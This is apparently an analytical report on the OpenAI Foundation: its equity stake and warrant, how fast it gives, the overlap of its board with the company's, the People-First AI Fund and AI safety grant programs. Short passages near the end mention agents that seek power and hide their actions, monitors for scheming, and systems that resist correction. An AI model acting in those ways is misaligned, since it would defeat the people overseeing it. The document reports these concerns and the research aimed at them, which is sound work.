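A warrant is a right to acquire shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will receive shares under this warrant if OpenAI's share price in October 2040 is more than ten times its October 2025 level. The further the price is above the set price at that time, the more shares the foundation will receive. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers.

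A common formula for warrants would work as follows. Suppose the share price was $100 in 2025, the set price is $1,000, and the warrant covers 10 million shares. If the price in 2040 is $900, the foundation gets nothing. If it is $2,000, the right to each share is worth $1,000 and the whole warrant is worth $10 billion, which the company could pay with 5 million new shares. At $4,000, the warrant is worth $30 billion, which would take 7.5 million new shares.

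The $26.8 billion in the tax filing is therefore an estimate of the current value of a distant payoff, which may turn out to be nothing. It makes up 16 percent of the foundation's reported assets.

Whether the exchange was good for the foundation depends mostly on how likely OpenAI was to be enormously successful. The simplified comparison below assumes that the nonprofit had a right to 2 percent of the first $1 trillion in profits, in line with 2023 press reports of its stake, and to all profits above that. The $1 trillion is invented, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. The comparison leaves out the warrant and any shares issued later.

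| Total profits paid out over time | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the foundation at about $1.3 trillion. Below that point the foundation is much better off with shares, but far above it, in the outcomes that made the cap worth having, it gives up most of the money it would have received under the cap. The warrant would return some of that money, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much without knowing its terms.

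In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit gave up most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and got 26 percent in return. He concedes that the earlier plan would have been far worse, but likens the outcome to talking a mugger down to half your money. *Not For Private Gain* is more cautious. It says it would be welcome if the shares and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, judged by the financial projections OpenAI has shown investors, but that this is unlikely.

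OpenAI replies that the foundation's board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. It adds that the shares and warrant together position the foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the terms were fair, because nearly all the nonprofit's directors who voted were also going to sit on the company's board. Delaware's review is better evidence, since Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the deal. However, Jennings did not say in her announcement what Moelis thought the old claim was worth. The California agreement contains no figure either, and Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he decided not to object.

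Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried to defeat the restructuring in court. His lawyer accused the attorneys general of approving a "hastily arranged deal" and promised to fight on (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its original purpose (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict left the foundation with its shares and its control of the company. It did not settle what the old profit claim was worth, and it left the attorneys general as the main people who can hold OpenAI to the terms of the exchange.

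### How shares become grants

Most grant recipients need cash for salaries and equipment, so the foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or find money elsewhere. Even its 2025 grants were about three times the cash it had at the start of that year. Selling shares is harder while OpenAI is private because, without a public market, a seller has to negotiate with particular buyers. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes the endowment as a single, illiquid stake.

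A stock market listing would make share sales much easier. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. In September it ruled out listing that year and said it was putting safety first, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December 1 the company expected to list in the first half of 2027.

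In the meantime, OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than expected.

After a listing, large shareholders usually have to wait some months before selling. The foundation's sales could also push the price down, but this risk is limited. If the foundation sold $8.35 billion of shares a year, or 5 percent of its reported assets, it would be selling less than 0.7 percent of a company worth $1.25 trillion.

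When OpenAI raises money by selling new shares, it dilutes the foundation's stake, so the foundation owns a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose a company worth $900 billion sells $100 billion of new shares at a fair price. Someone who owned 26 percent before the sale now owns 23.4 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, and the stake is still worth $234 billion. Dilution reduces the owner's share of the votes, but it reduces the value of the stake only if the new shares are sold for less than they are worth.

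Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), so the foundation very probably now owns less than 26 percent of the company. Its stake has still gained value on paper. Even a 20 percent stake would be worth $250 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking.

The larger danger is that the foundation's funding depends on one company. A foundation with a broad portfolio can carry on if one investment fails, but a collapse in OpenAI's share price would destroy most of this foundation's future giving. OpenAI's latest results are mixed. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation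 Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Selling shares early and investing the money elsewhere would protect the foundation's budget from such a fall, but the foundation would miss part of any later rise. The foundation was set up to share in the gains from AGI, so the chance of that rise is much of its reason for holding the shares.

### How much the foundation gives

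In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its name for building society's defenses against AI's risks. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, set a goal of at least $1 billion over the following year. The $1 billion also covers jobs and community programs, and part of it counts toward the $25 billion.

| Amount | What it is | Share of $167 billion |
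|---|---|---|
| $41 million | Grants awarded in 2025 | 0.025% |
| $1 billion | Pledged in March 2026 for the next year | 0.6% |
| $8.35 billion | What a 5 percent payout would be | 5% |
| $25 billion | Pledged in October 2025 with no timetable | 15% |

In the eight months to early December 2026, the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The foundation has approved enough grants to meet its one-year goal well ahead of time, but has not yet paid out the full amount. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to fulfil the $25 billion pledge, even if every grant counted toward it, compared with three years at $8.35 billion a year.

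No law requires the faster pace, because the 5 percent rule applies only to private foundations and the OpenAI Foundation is not one. Private foundation status would also complicate its control of OpenAI, because US tax law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20 percent of a company's voting stock.

The comparison with 5 percent is too harsh for 2025, because the foundation received its shares only two months before the end of the year, and a private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to make that year's payments. The comparison is fairer for 2026 and later. The foundation's main excuse for giving slowly is that it has few people to choose and check grants. In August 2026 it called its team "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. The excuse is reasonable for a new organization, but it gets weaker each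 year because the foundation can afford to hire almost anyone.

### One board in two roles

In October 2025 the foundation had eight directors. Seven of them, including Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in mid-2026, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the foundation's board in September. If nobody has left, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to oversee.

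OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards is a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because boards with different members could issue conflicting orders, and managers would find it harder to mislead directors who know the business well. But the foundation's strongest power is dismissing the company's directors, and most of the foundation's directors would now have to use it against themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain warns that this power would be "effectively meaningless" if the foundation's directors put the company first.

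The remedies in the California agreement are modest. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to the foundation and the company, but the company's compliance chief provides the training, together with outside lawyers. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who is independent.

Both attorneys general also required that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's version of this condition. California's version requires a "current" director, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement. If "current" refers to the date of signing, one of the directors serving then would have had to leave the company's board by late October 2026. In early November, no headline on the OpenAI Foundation's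 news page mentioned such a move.

Conflicts of interest matter most for safety. Suppose the committee is considering delaying a powerful model, which would lower OpenAI's value by 10 percent. Based on the 2025 filing, the foundation would lose about $14 billion on its shares, fourteen times what it approved in grants between the spring and December of 2026. Directors may consider only the mission when deciding, but they could tell themselves that $14 billion for curing diseases is part of the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant worsens this conflict by giving the foundation a reason to favor speed, since the foundation gains if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

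### The Safety and Security Committee and Christiano

When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations, according to OpenAI (2024). He is no longer a member, and the committee can now halt releases. Besides Kolter, it includes Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Both also sit on the company's board.

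Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021, he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

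Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, and called these numbers subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

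Two developments worry Christiano most. If AI systems take over AI research, they could improve themselves very quickly, and he thinks this could begin within several months or take several years. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Faster progress would make the second problem harder to fix and the consequences of failing worse.

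He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behavior and results they can verify. That is sensible advice for judging the committee too. Christiano is a well-informed critic, but he has one vote on the committee and none on the company's board, and the public will find it hard to tell whether he has changed a decision. If his estimate is roughly right, the pace of the foundation's safety grants also matters, because money from the warrant in 2040 would come too late for the risk he describes.

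### The missing executive director

The foundation announced in March 2026 that it was looking for an executive director. It had not named one by late June, according to Inside Philanthropy, and its news headlines in early November included no appointment.

The foundation has filled several posts below executive director, often with people from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs AI resilience, co-founded the company. Anna Makanju, who helps nonprofits adopt AI, was one of its vice presidents, and Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early employee. The main outsiders are Jacob Trefethen, who came from Coefficient Giving to run the health program, and Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer. An executive director from outside OpenAI would give the foundation a leader who does not also answer to the company. Until it appoints one, its program heads report to a board made up largely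 of the company's directors.

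## The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission and the People-First AI Fund

In April 2025, while its restructuring was undecided, OpenAI convened a temporary advisory group, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, to suggest what its nonprofit should do. The commission reported in July. Its main result is the People-First AI Fund, which has since awarded $100 million to US nonprofits.

### Who sat on the commission

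OpenAI's board told the company to convene the commission, so the organization that wanted advice also picked its advisers. On April 2, OpenAI (2025) said that the commission would report within 90 days and that the board would "consider" what it found. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) named four advisers and a convener:

- Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union in 1962
- Monica Lozano, a former publisher of the Spanish-language newspaper *La Opinión* who had recently led the College Futures Foundation
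- Robert Ross, who ran The California Endowment, a health foundation, for more than two decades
- Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor, and a longtime Republican fundraiser according to Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025)
- Daniel Zingale, the convener, who had advised California governors of both parties and had also worked at The California Endowment

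The commission's members knew a great deal about community organizing and philanthropy, and Ross had especially relevant experience. In the 1990s, California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses only if their charitable assets went to the public good. Ross helped lead the conversion that created The California Endowment, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). None of the five biographies OpenAI published mentions work on AI.

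OpenAI asked the advisers how its philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues", taking account of the promise and risks of AI. It also asked them to collect ideas from people in health, science, education and public services, particularly in California. The advisers commented on whether the nonprofit should keep control of the company and how large a stake it should receive, although OpenAI had not asked them about either. Their recommendations did not bind the board, and the commission disbanded after delivering them.

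### Whom the commission heard

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) reports that it heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations over three months. It held seven listening sessions, sent formal requests for input and took comments online. Its members also spoke individually with acquaintances, colleagues and organizations relevant to the topic.

The commission said that the organizations it heard from represent over 7 million Americans, though about 500 people took part.

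Most of the organizations are Californian, and a few, such as the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the College Futures Foundation and The California Endowment, have close ties to the advisers. But the commission also heard OpenAI's critics. LatinoProsperity, PICO California and the San Francisco Foundation took part, and all three belong to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that formed to protect the nonprofit's assets and independence. A few groups that work on AI risk also took part, including the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

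Zingale told Newsday in July 2025 that the advisers had decided early on to have no contact with Altman, to protect their independence. They did meet senior OpenAI researchers and praised their humility. Some communities were skeptical of the exercise because earlier researchers had collected their views and changed nothing. The commission acknowledged this in its report and called the skepticism a form of accountability.

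None of the 500 people had a vote on the recommendations or, later, on the grants. Participatory grantmaking would have given them one.

### What became of the recommendations

The commission made ten main recommendations, mostly in sweeping language. It wanted the nonprofit to act as a "civic platform" that shares power with communities, rather than as a conventional foundation that hands out money. It also made many practical proposals, including some unusual ones, such as a written rule that a human must always lead the nonprofit. Zingale told Newsday that this was a serious recommendation and "a sign of the times".

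OpenAI's board thanked the commission and called the contributions "valuable input", but did not commit to anything specific. The table compares the main practical proposals with what OpenAI and its foundation have done since.

| Proposal | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit under the attorneys general's supervision | The October 2025 agreements continued it | Adopted |
| Hold open calls for grants | Open calls in 2025 and 2026 | Adopted |
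| Teach people about AI | A priority of the 2025 grants, and a smaller theme in 2026 | Adopted, then reduced |
| Give the nonprofit far more money | Shares worth about $130 billion, and a pledge to grant $1 billion in a year | Partly adopted |
| Value the nonprofit's assets fairly and openly | Delaware hired a bank to analyze the deal, but its announcement put no value on the old profit claim | Partly adopted |
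| Make the board independent of business interests | New conflict-of-interest training, but largely the same directors on both boards | Partly adopted |
| Create a fast emergency fund, designed with community groups | The People-First AI Fund, which is fast but centers on AI | Partly adopted |
| Set up regional hubs to help choose grants | Some community foundations may regrant money from 2026 | Partly adopted |
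| Send OpenAI researchers and others to help nonprofits use AI | A foundation program to help nonprofits adopt AI | Partly adopted |
| Adopt a binding "people-first" charter | Only a promise to keep following the 2018 charter | No visible response |
| Limit the terms of staff who choose grants, and require a human leader | No such rules announced | No visible response |
| Publish how public input changes decisions | General references to community feedback | No visible response |
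| Commission an independent report card after a year | None announced | No visible response |

OpenAI has followed the commission's advice on what to fund more readily than its advice on who should decide. Most of the proposals that got no visible response would have limited the discretion of the nonprofit's board and staff, or made it easier for outsiders to judge them.

The commission was not responsible for everything in the first column that happened. The attorneys general could challenge the restructuring in court, so they had little need for an advisory group to help them win continued supervision. The nonprofit's stake also came out of the negotiations over the restructuring. Even so, the nonprofit's giving grew quickly. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, and more than five times as much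 in 2025.

The People-First AI Fund is much easier to trace to the commission. OpenAI pledged the first $50 million in the same month as the report, and the foundation says it launched the fund on the commission's recommendation.

None of the ten main recommendations calls for research on AI safety, which is odd advice for a nonprofit whose founders wanted AGI to be safe. Elsewhere in the report, the commission says the nonprofit should pay for independent safety research and for civil society groups to test AI systems for harm, but this is one of ten strategic priorities, alongside the arts, storytelling and the environment. The choice of advisers probably explains much of this. A panel that included a few AI researchers might have written a very different list after hearing the same 500 people.

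### The first round of grants

OpenAI accepted applications to the fund from September 8 to October 8, 2025. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) limited the money to US public charities that work mainly in the United States and spend less than $10 million a year, with preference for those spending more than $500,000. OpenAI excluded university centers and other parts of larger institutions, groups that would pass the money on, and projects that operate under another charity's legal status.

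Applicants did not need to have used AI before. They did have to work in one of three areas:

- AI literacy, such as training teachers or clergy to explain the technology
- community innovation, in which residents help decide how local services use AI
- economic opportunity, such as preparing young people for new kinds of jobs

Nearly 3,000 organizations applied. People rather than software reviewed the applications in several stages, with help from outside experts, according to Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the board then made the final decisions. The 208 groups chosen were about 7 percent of applicants, and their grants averaged about $195,000.

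The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. It proposed to look into developing two apps. One would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the relevant passages, so that the musicians know what to practice. The grant is unrestricted, so the orchestra could instead spend the money on music teachers.

Adam Hertzman, a philanthropic consultant whose wife sits on the orchestra's board, helped with its application. He thought that few small and medium-sized nonprofits had heard of the fund, and would have expected more applications for such large grants with so simple a form. A month-long open call favors groups with someone watching for such opportunities, even if any eligible group can apply.

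The preference for budgets above $500,000 also worked against the smallest groups, including many of the neighborhood groups that the commission hoped to strengthen. The preference has a practical basis, since $195,000 could overwhelm an organization that normally spends $100,000 a year, and small groups often lack audited accounts.

### The grants chosen by the board

In the first half of 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave the remaining $9.5 million to five health organizations and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, on the board's recommendation rather than through the open call. That averages about $1.6 million per organization, eight times the average open-call grant.

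Every Cure, one of the five, looks for new uses for existing medicines. Its software scores about 3,000 approved drugs against roughly 18,500 diseases, and researchers then examine the most promising matches. Drugs already on the market have passed basic safety tests, so finding a new use for one costs much less than inventing a new drug. Another recipient, Dollar For, helps low-income patients apply to have their hospital bills forgiven.

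These projects are larger and more technical than most in the open call, and their benefits should be easier to measure. The open-call rules would have excluded one of them, the Manton Center at Boston Children's Hospital, because it is part of a larger institution. The foundation says health and local journalism were strong themes among the first-round grants, so the open call influenced the board's choices. The community groups had no further say in which organizations received the money.

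| | Open call, 2025 | Board's choice, 2026 | Open call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total awarded | $40.5 million | $9.5 million | $50 million |
| Recipients | 208 | 6 | 163 |
| Average grant | $195,000 | $1.6 million | $307,000 |
| Applicants | nearly 3,000 | no open call | no figure |

### New priorities in 2026

For the second open call, the foundation replaced all three priorities with community support services (such as legal aid and help with disability benefits), arts and culture, and local journalism. It attributed the changes to lessons from the first round and "feedback from communities", but did not say which lessons or whose feedback.

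The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) explains in more detail why the new areas matter. The foundation thinks AI could reduce paperwork at legal aid offices and similar groups that help people through complicated systems, so that staff can reach more people. It also thinks AI could help small arts organizations spend less time on administration and help local newsrooms make reliable information easier to find.

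The new list partly follows the commission, which had asked for money for the arts and local storytelling. Zingale told Newsday that the nonprofit should support "human to human activities". But economic opportunity is no longer one of the fund's priorities, even though closing economic gaps was the first of the commission's three overall aims. The foundation may have dropped this priority because it was planning separate grants for jobs and the economy. If so, community groups lost a chance to apply for that money under the fund's generous terms.

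The foundation also changed who could apply. It expected to favor applicants with budgets of $1 million to $8 million because demand was so high. It admitted some community foundations and other regranting groups, on the grounds that they can reach grassroots projects that struggle to get money from large funders. Regranters do not receive unrestricted money, and they must keep to the fund's priorities and accept closer checks on their spending.

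On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C. JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools that help tenants understand their rent records and respond to eviction cases. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable and may build an AI companion that introduces newcomers to jazz. The Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 news organizations, is coordinating a network for them to learn about AI together.

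Most of the recipients were new to the fund. This spreads the money more widely, but it is hard to reconcile with the commission's call for long-term commitments. A group that uses a one-time grant to hire someone has to find another source for the salary the following year.

### The consultation and the restructuring

Some critics thought OpenAI convened the commission mainly to win support for its restructuring. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that OpenAI named the advisers about a week after nonprofits and labor groups asked Bonta to stop its plan. OpenAI needed Bonta's approval, and it had to restructure by the end of the year to receive all of the $40 billion it was raising. A short consultation centered on California and led by well-known Californians was a sensible way to build support there.

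The advisers showed some independence from OpenAI. They wrote that AI was too consequential for private interests to govern, asked for a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets and described supervision by the attorneys general as a strength. Their July report also defended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, but other people had won that concession from the company about two months earlier.

The commission asked for less independence than OpenAI's strongest critics did. It said that the nonprofit's directors should put the public mission first and follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, but not that they should stay off the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that California's health insurance conversions had produced foundations governed separately from the companies that generated their wealth. Ross had run one of those foundations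 for two decades, so the commission must have known about that option. The omission is serious because separate boards would have done more for the nonprofit's independence than anything in the report.

There is no public evidence that the commission changed either attorney general's mind. It probably helped OpenAI show good faith at a useful moment, though the advisers may still have been sincere and done some good. Ross later said one could see an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company.

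### Goodwill and critics

Larks (2025) complained in *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants* that the foundation seemed to have no real criterion except reaching as many politicians' constituencies as possible. A commenter on the post suggested counting the grants as part of OpenAI's marketing budget. Vox Media noted that most recipients had little or no connection to AI, and that several belonged to the coalition that had opposed OpenAI.

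The charge about constituencies is weaker for the second round, because the foundation made 163 grants, easily enough to reach all 50 states if that had been its goal, but left out 15. The small number of technology groups is also less suspicious given that the fund was meant for community organizations at every stage of using AI, including those with no experience of it.

Some of the grants went to OpenAI's critics. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000, more than twice the average. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the grant came with no restrictions on advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity. PICO still planned to stay in Eyes on OpenAI and keep pressing the foundation to give more.

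That organization is large and confident, and the pressure may be greater on groups that have not yet received anything. About 2,800 applicants failed to win grants in 2025, and many of them could hope to win one in a later round if they avoided antagonizing OpenAI. OpenAI had also subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, in its lawsuit with Musk, seeking their internal communications and evidence of any links to him. Ross called the subpoenas "distressing". A small charity deciding whether to criticize OpenAI in public would have known about both the grants and the subpoenas.

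Other critics are less concerned with motives than with the size of the grants or who controls the foundation. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, called the first round "an embarrassingly small amount" given OpenAI's resources. The foundation can answer that criticism by giving more, and it began to do so with its later $1 billion pledge. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity objects that the same people control the charity and the company. She called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion.

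### Customers

Goldman also wondered whether OpenAI's philanthropy would end up encouraging nonprofits to buy its products. There was reason to ask, because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in April 2025 that the effort would put "powerful AI tools in the hands of nonprofits" and save them money on overhead and staff.

The fund's rules partly answer this objection. Recipients can use any AI product or none, and the fund promised in its 2026 call that an applicant's choice of provider would not affect funding decisions. The fund's size also makes a sales motive unlikely. Even if recipients spent all $100 million on OpenAI's products, that would equal about 0.2 percent of the company's annual revenue at its recent rate.

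OpenAI may still benefit without setting any conditions. ChatGPT is the best-known AI product, so a nonprofit that starts experimenting with AI is likely to try it. The Pittsburgh orchestra was already using it and said so in its application. There is no evidence that mentioning ChatGPT helped, but applicants could reasonably have guessed that it wouldn't hurt. The foundation could test for favoritism by hiding product names from reviewers, or by publishing which products successful and unsuccessful applicants said they used.

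### Only American groups

OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, yet both open calls excluded organizations outside the United States. Nick Laing, a commenter on Larks's post, made a rough guess that global health charities do 10 to 1,000 times as much good per dollar as most of the groups on the first list. The reasoning behind this guess is sound, because the same sum buys far more basic health care in a poor country than in a rich one, and far fewer donors compete to fund it there.

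US law does not force this choice, since American charities can make grants abroad if they take care over how the money is used. The limit seems to have come from the consultation, which included no listening sessions in Kenya or India. The commission wrote that "all means all" but chose to begin with the communities its members knew best, and it advised the nonprofit to root its work in "the real terrain of American life".

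The foundation's best reply is that it has other programs. The OpenAI Foundation lists a project on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, most of whom live in poorer countries. Every Cure's discoveries could help patients anywhere, because the drugs it studies already exist and many are cheap. Still, outsiders can propose their own ideas to the foundation only through its open calls, and people in poorer countries cannot apply.

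### What the grants have achieved

There is almost no evidence yet about the fund's results. The foundation planned to pay the first 208 grants by the end of 2025, so recipients have had less than a year to use them. The foundation's announcements describe plans and hopes, along with some achievements that predate the grants.

The foundation reports that the Rural Opportunity Institute, a 2026 recipient in North Carolina, used AI for back-office work and helped partner schools double their Medicaid revenue, and that the number of students receiving mental health services tripled. The foundation announced these results with the grant, so the grant cannot have caused them. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from the institute's staff. Similarly, Dollar For had eliminated more than $150 million in medical debt before its grant, and it has not yet reached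 its goal of $1 billion.

Unrestricted grants are hard to evaluate one at a time, but the fund is unusually well placed to evaluate them together because it turned down about 2,800 applicants in the first round, some of whom must have come close to getting a grant. The foundation could compare those near misses with the groups that narrowly succeeded, looking at how many people each served, how its finances held up and whether it was still using AI two years later. Ideally, it would choose grantees by lottery from applicants whom reviewers rated about equally, so that only chance determined who received a grant. Either study would cost little compared with the grants, and the foundation could use the results to decide whether to spend the next $50 million in the same way.

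## Grants for AI safety from AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation

AI companies do much of the safety research on their models themselves, but since 2023 they have also paid outsiders to study the risks their products create. Their first programs were around $10 million each. By June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was preparing more than $130 million in grants under its AI Resilience program, over twice the combined size of the three earlier programs described below. Some of that money may go to organizations that evaluate OpenAI's models.

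### Earlier programs

In 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems much more capable than people, which means making them do what people intend. OpenAI ran the program, but at least half of the money reportedly came from Schmidt's side. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably check the code, so training methods that depend on human judgment might stop working.

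Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it to live on and half for computing and research. OpenAI welcomed people who had never worked on alignment and promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. It was particularly interested in these subjects:

- weak-to-strong generalization, or whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model (researchers can test this now by letting a small model label training examples for a larger one, then checking whether the larger model outperforms its teacher)
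- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might lead to a lie detector for AI
- scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems

The list matched the agenda of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in May 2024 after both team leaders resigned. A company can drop a research area whenever its priorities change, and outsiders who entered the field for its grants then have to find another funder.

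Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, started the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. They and philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, gave it over $10 million in total.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organizations, chosen from over 100 applicants, that shared more than $5 million. Most of their projects measure or detect dangerous behavior. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The monitors do this without examining the model's inner workings. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing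 how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, originally managed the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum took over. The Forum is the companies' own association, and the fund was meant partly to pay for independent evaluations of their models. The Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

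Companies fund researchers less directly through the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. The first donors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and British research agencies. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined later, raising the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

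The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute checked each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants then worked with its staff to improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to act on its own goals as little as possible. Another grant supports economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how incentives and memory limits could shape an AI system's behavior. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose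 results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

OpenAI said its money would affect how many projects the institute could support but not which ones, Particle News reported. The institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026.

### The argument from fire and electricity

Zaremba, who runs the AI Resilience program, introduced it in June 2026 with an argument based on how societies made fire and electricity safer. Fire kept people warm and cooked their food, but it also burned down cities until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began lighting Manhattan in 1882, badly protected wires soon electrocuted workers and bystanders in cities across the country, and some cities debated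 giving up electricity. Insulation, circuit breakers, a national electrical code and independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories eventually made electricity safe enough for a child to use.

Zaremba concludes that technologies like fire and electricity do not become safe on their own, and that AI needs similar layers of protection much sooner. Societies had millennia to learn to live with fire and decades with electricity, but Zaremba expects them to have only years with AI.

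OpenAI's outlook has changed. Zaremba writes that its early team thought AI would benefit society mainly if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment. The foundation still treats alignment as critical, but as "only one part of the puzzle". It also wants independent research, public infrastructure, coordination across the industry and new kinds of expertise.

There is a good case for the broader view. A model that obeyed every user would also obey a terrorist, and one company's well-aligned model does not stop a criminal from using another company's. Vaccines, air filters and secure hospital computers would help no matter which model caused the harm.

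However, the analogy fits some risks much better than others. Cities could learn from their fires because the survivors rebuilt, and most electrical accidents hurt a few people at a time. After a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody would be able to write a better safety code. A highly capable system that resisted correction might also get past the defenses the rest of the program is meant to build, so a failure of alignment could make the other work useless.

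The history of electricity also suggests that a funder's incentives matter, though Zaremba does not make this point. Insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in its early years, and they had a direct financial reason to want honest tests because they lost money when buildings burned. The OpenAI Foundation's incentives are more mixed because its wealth depends on the success of a company whose products need testing.

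### What the AI Resilience program would fund

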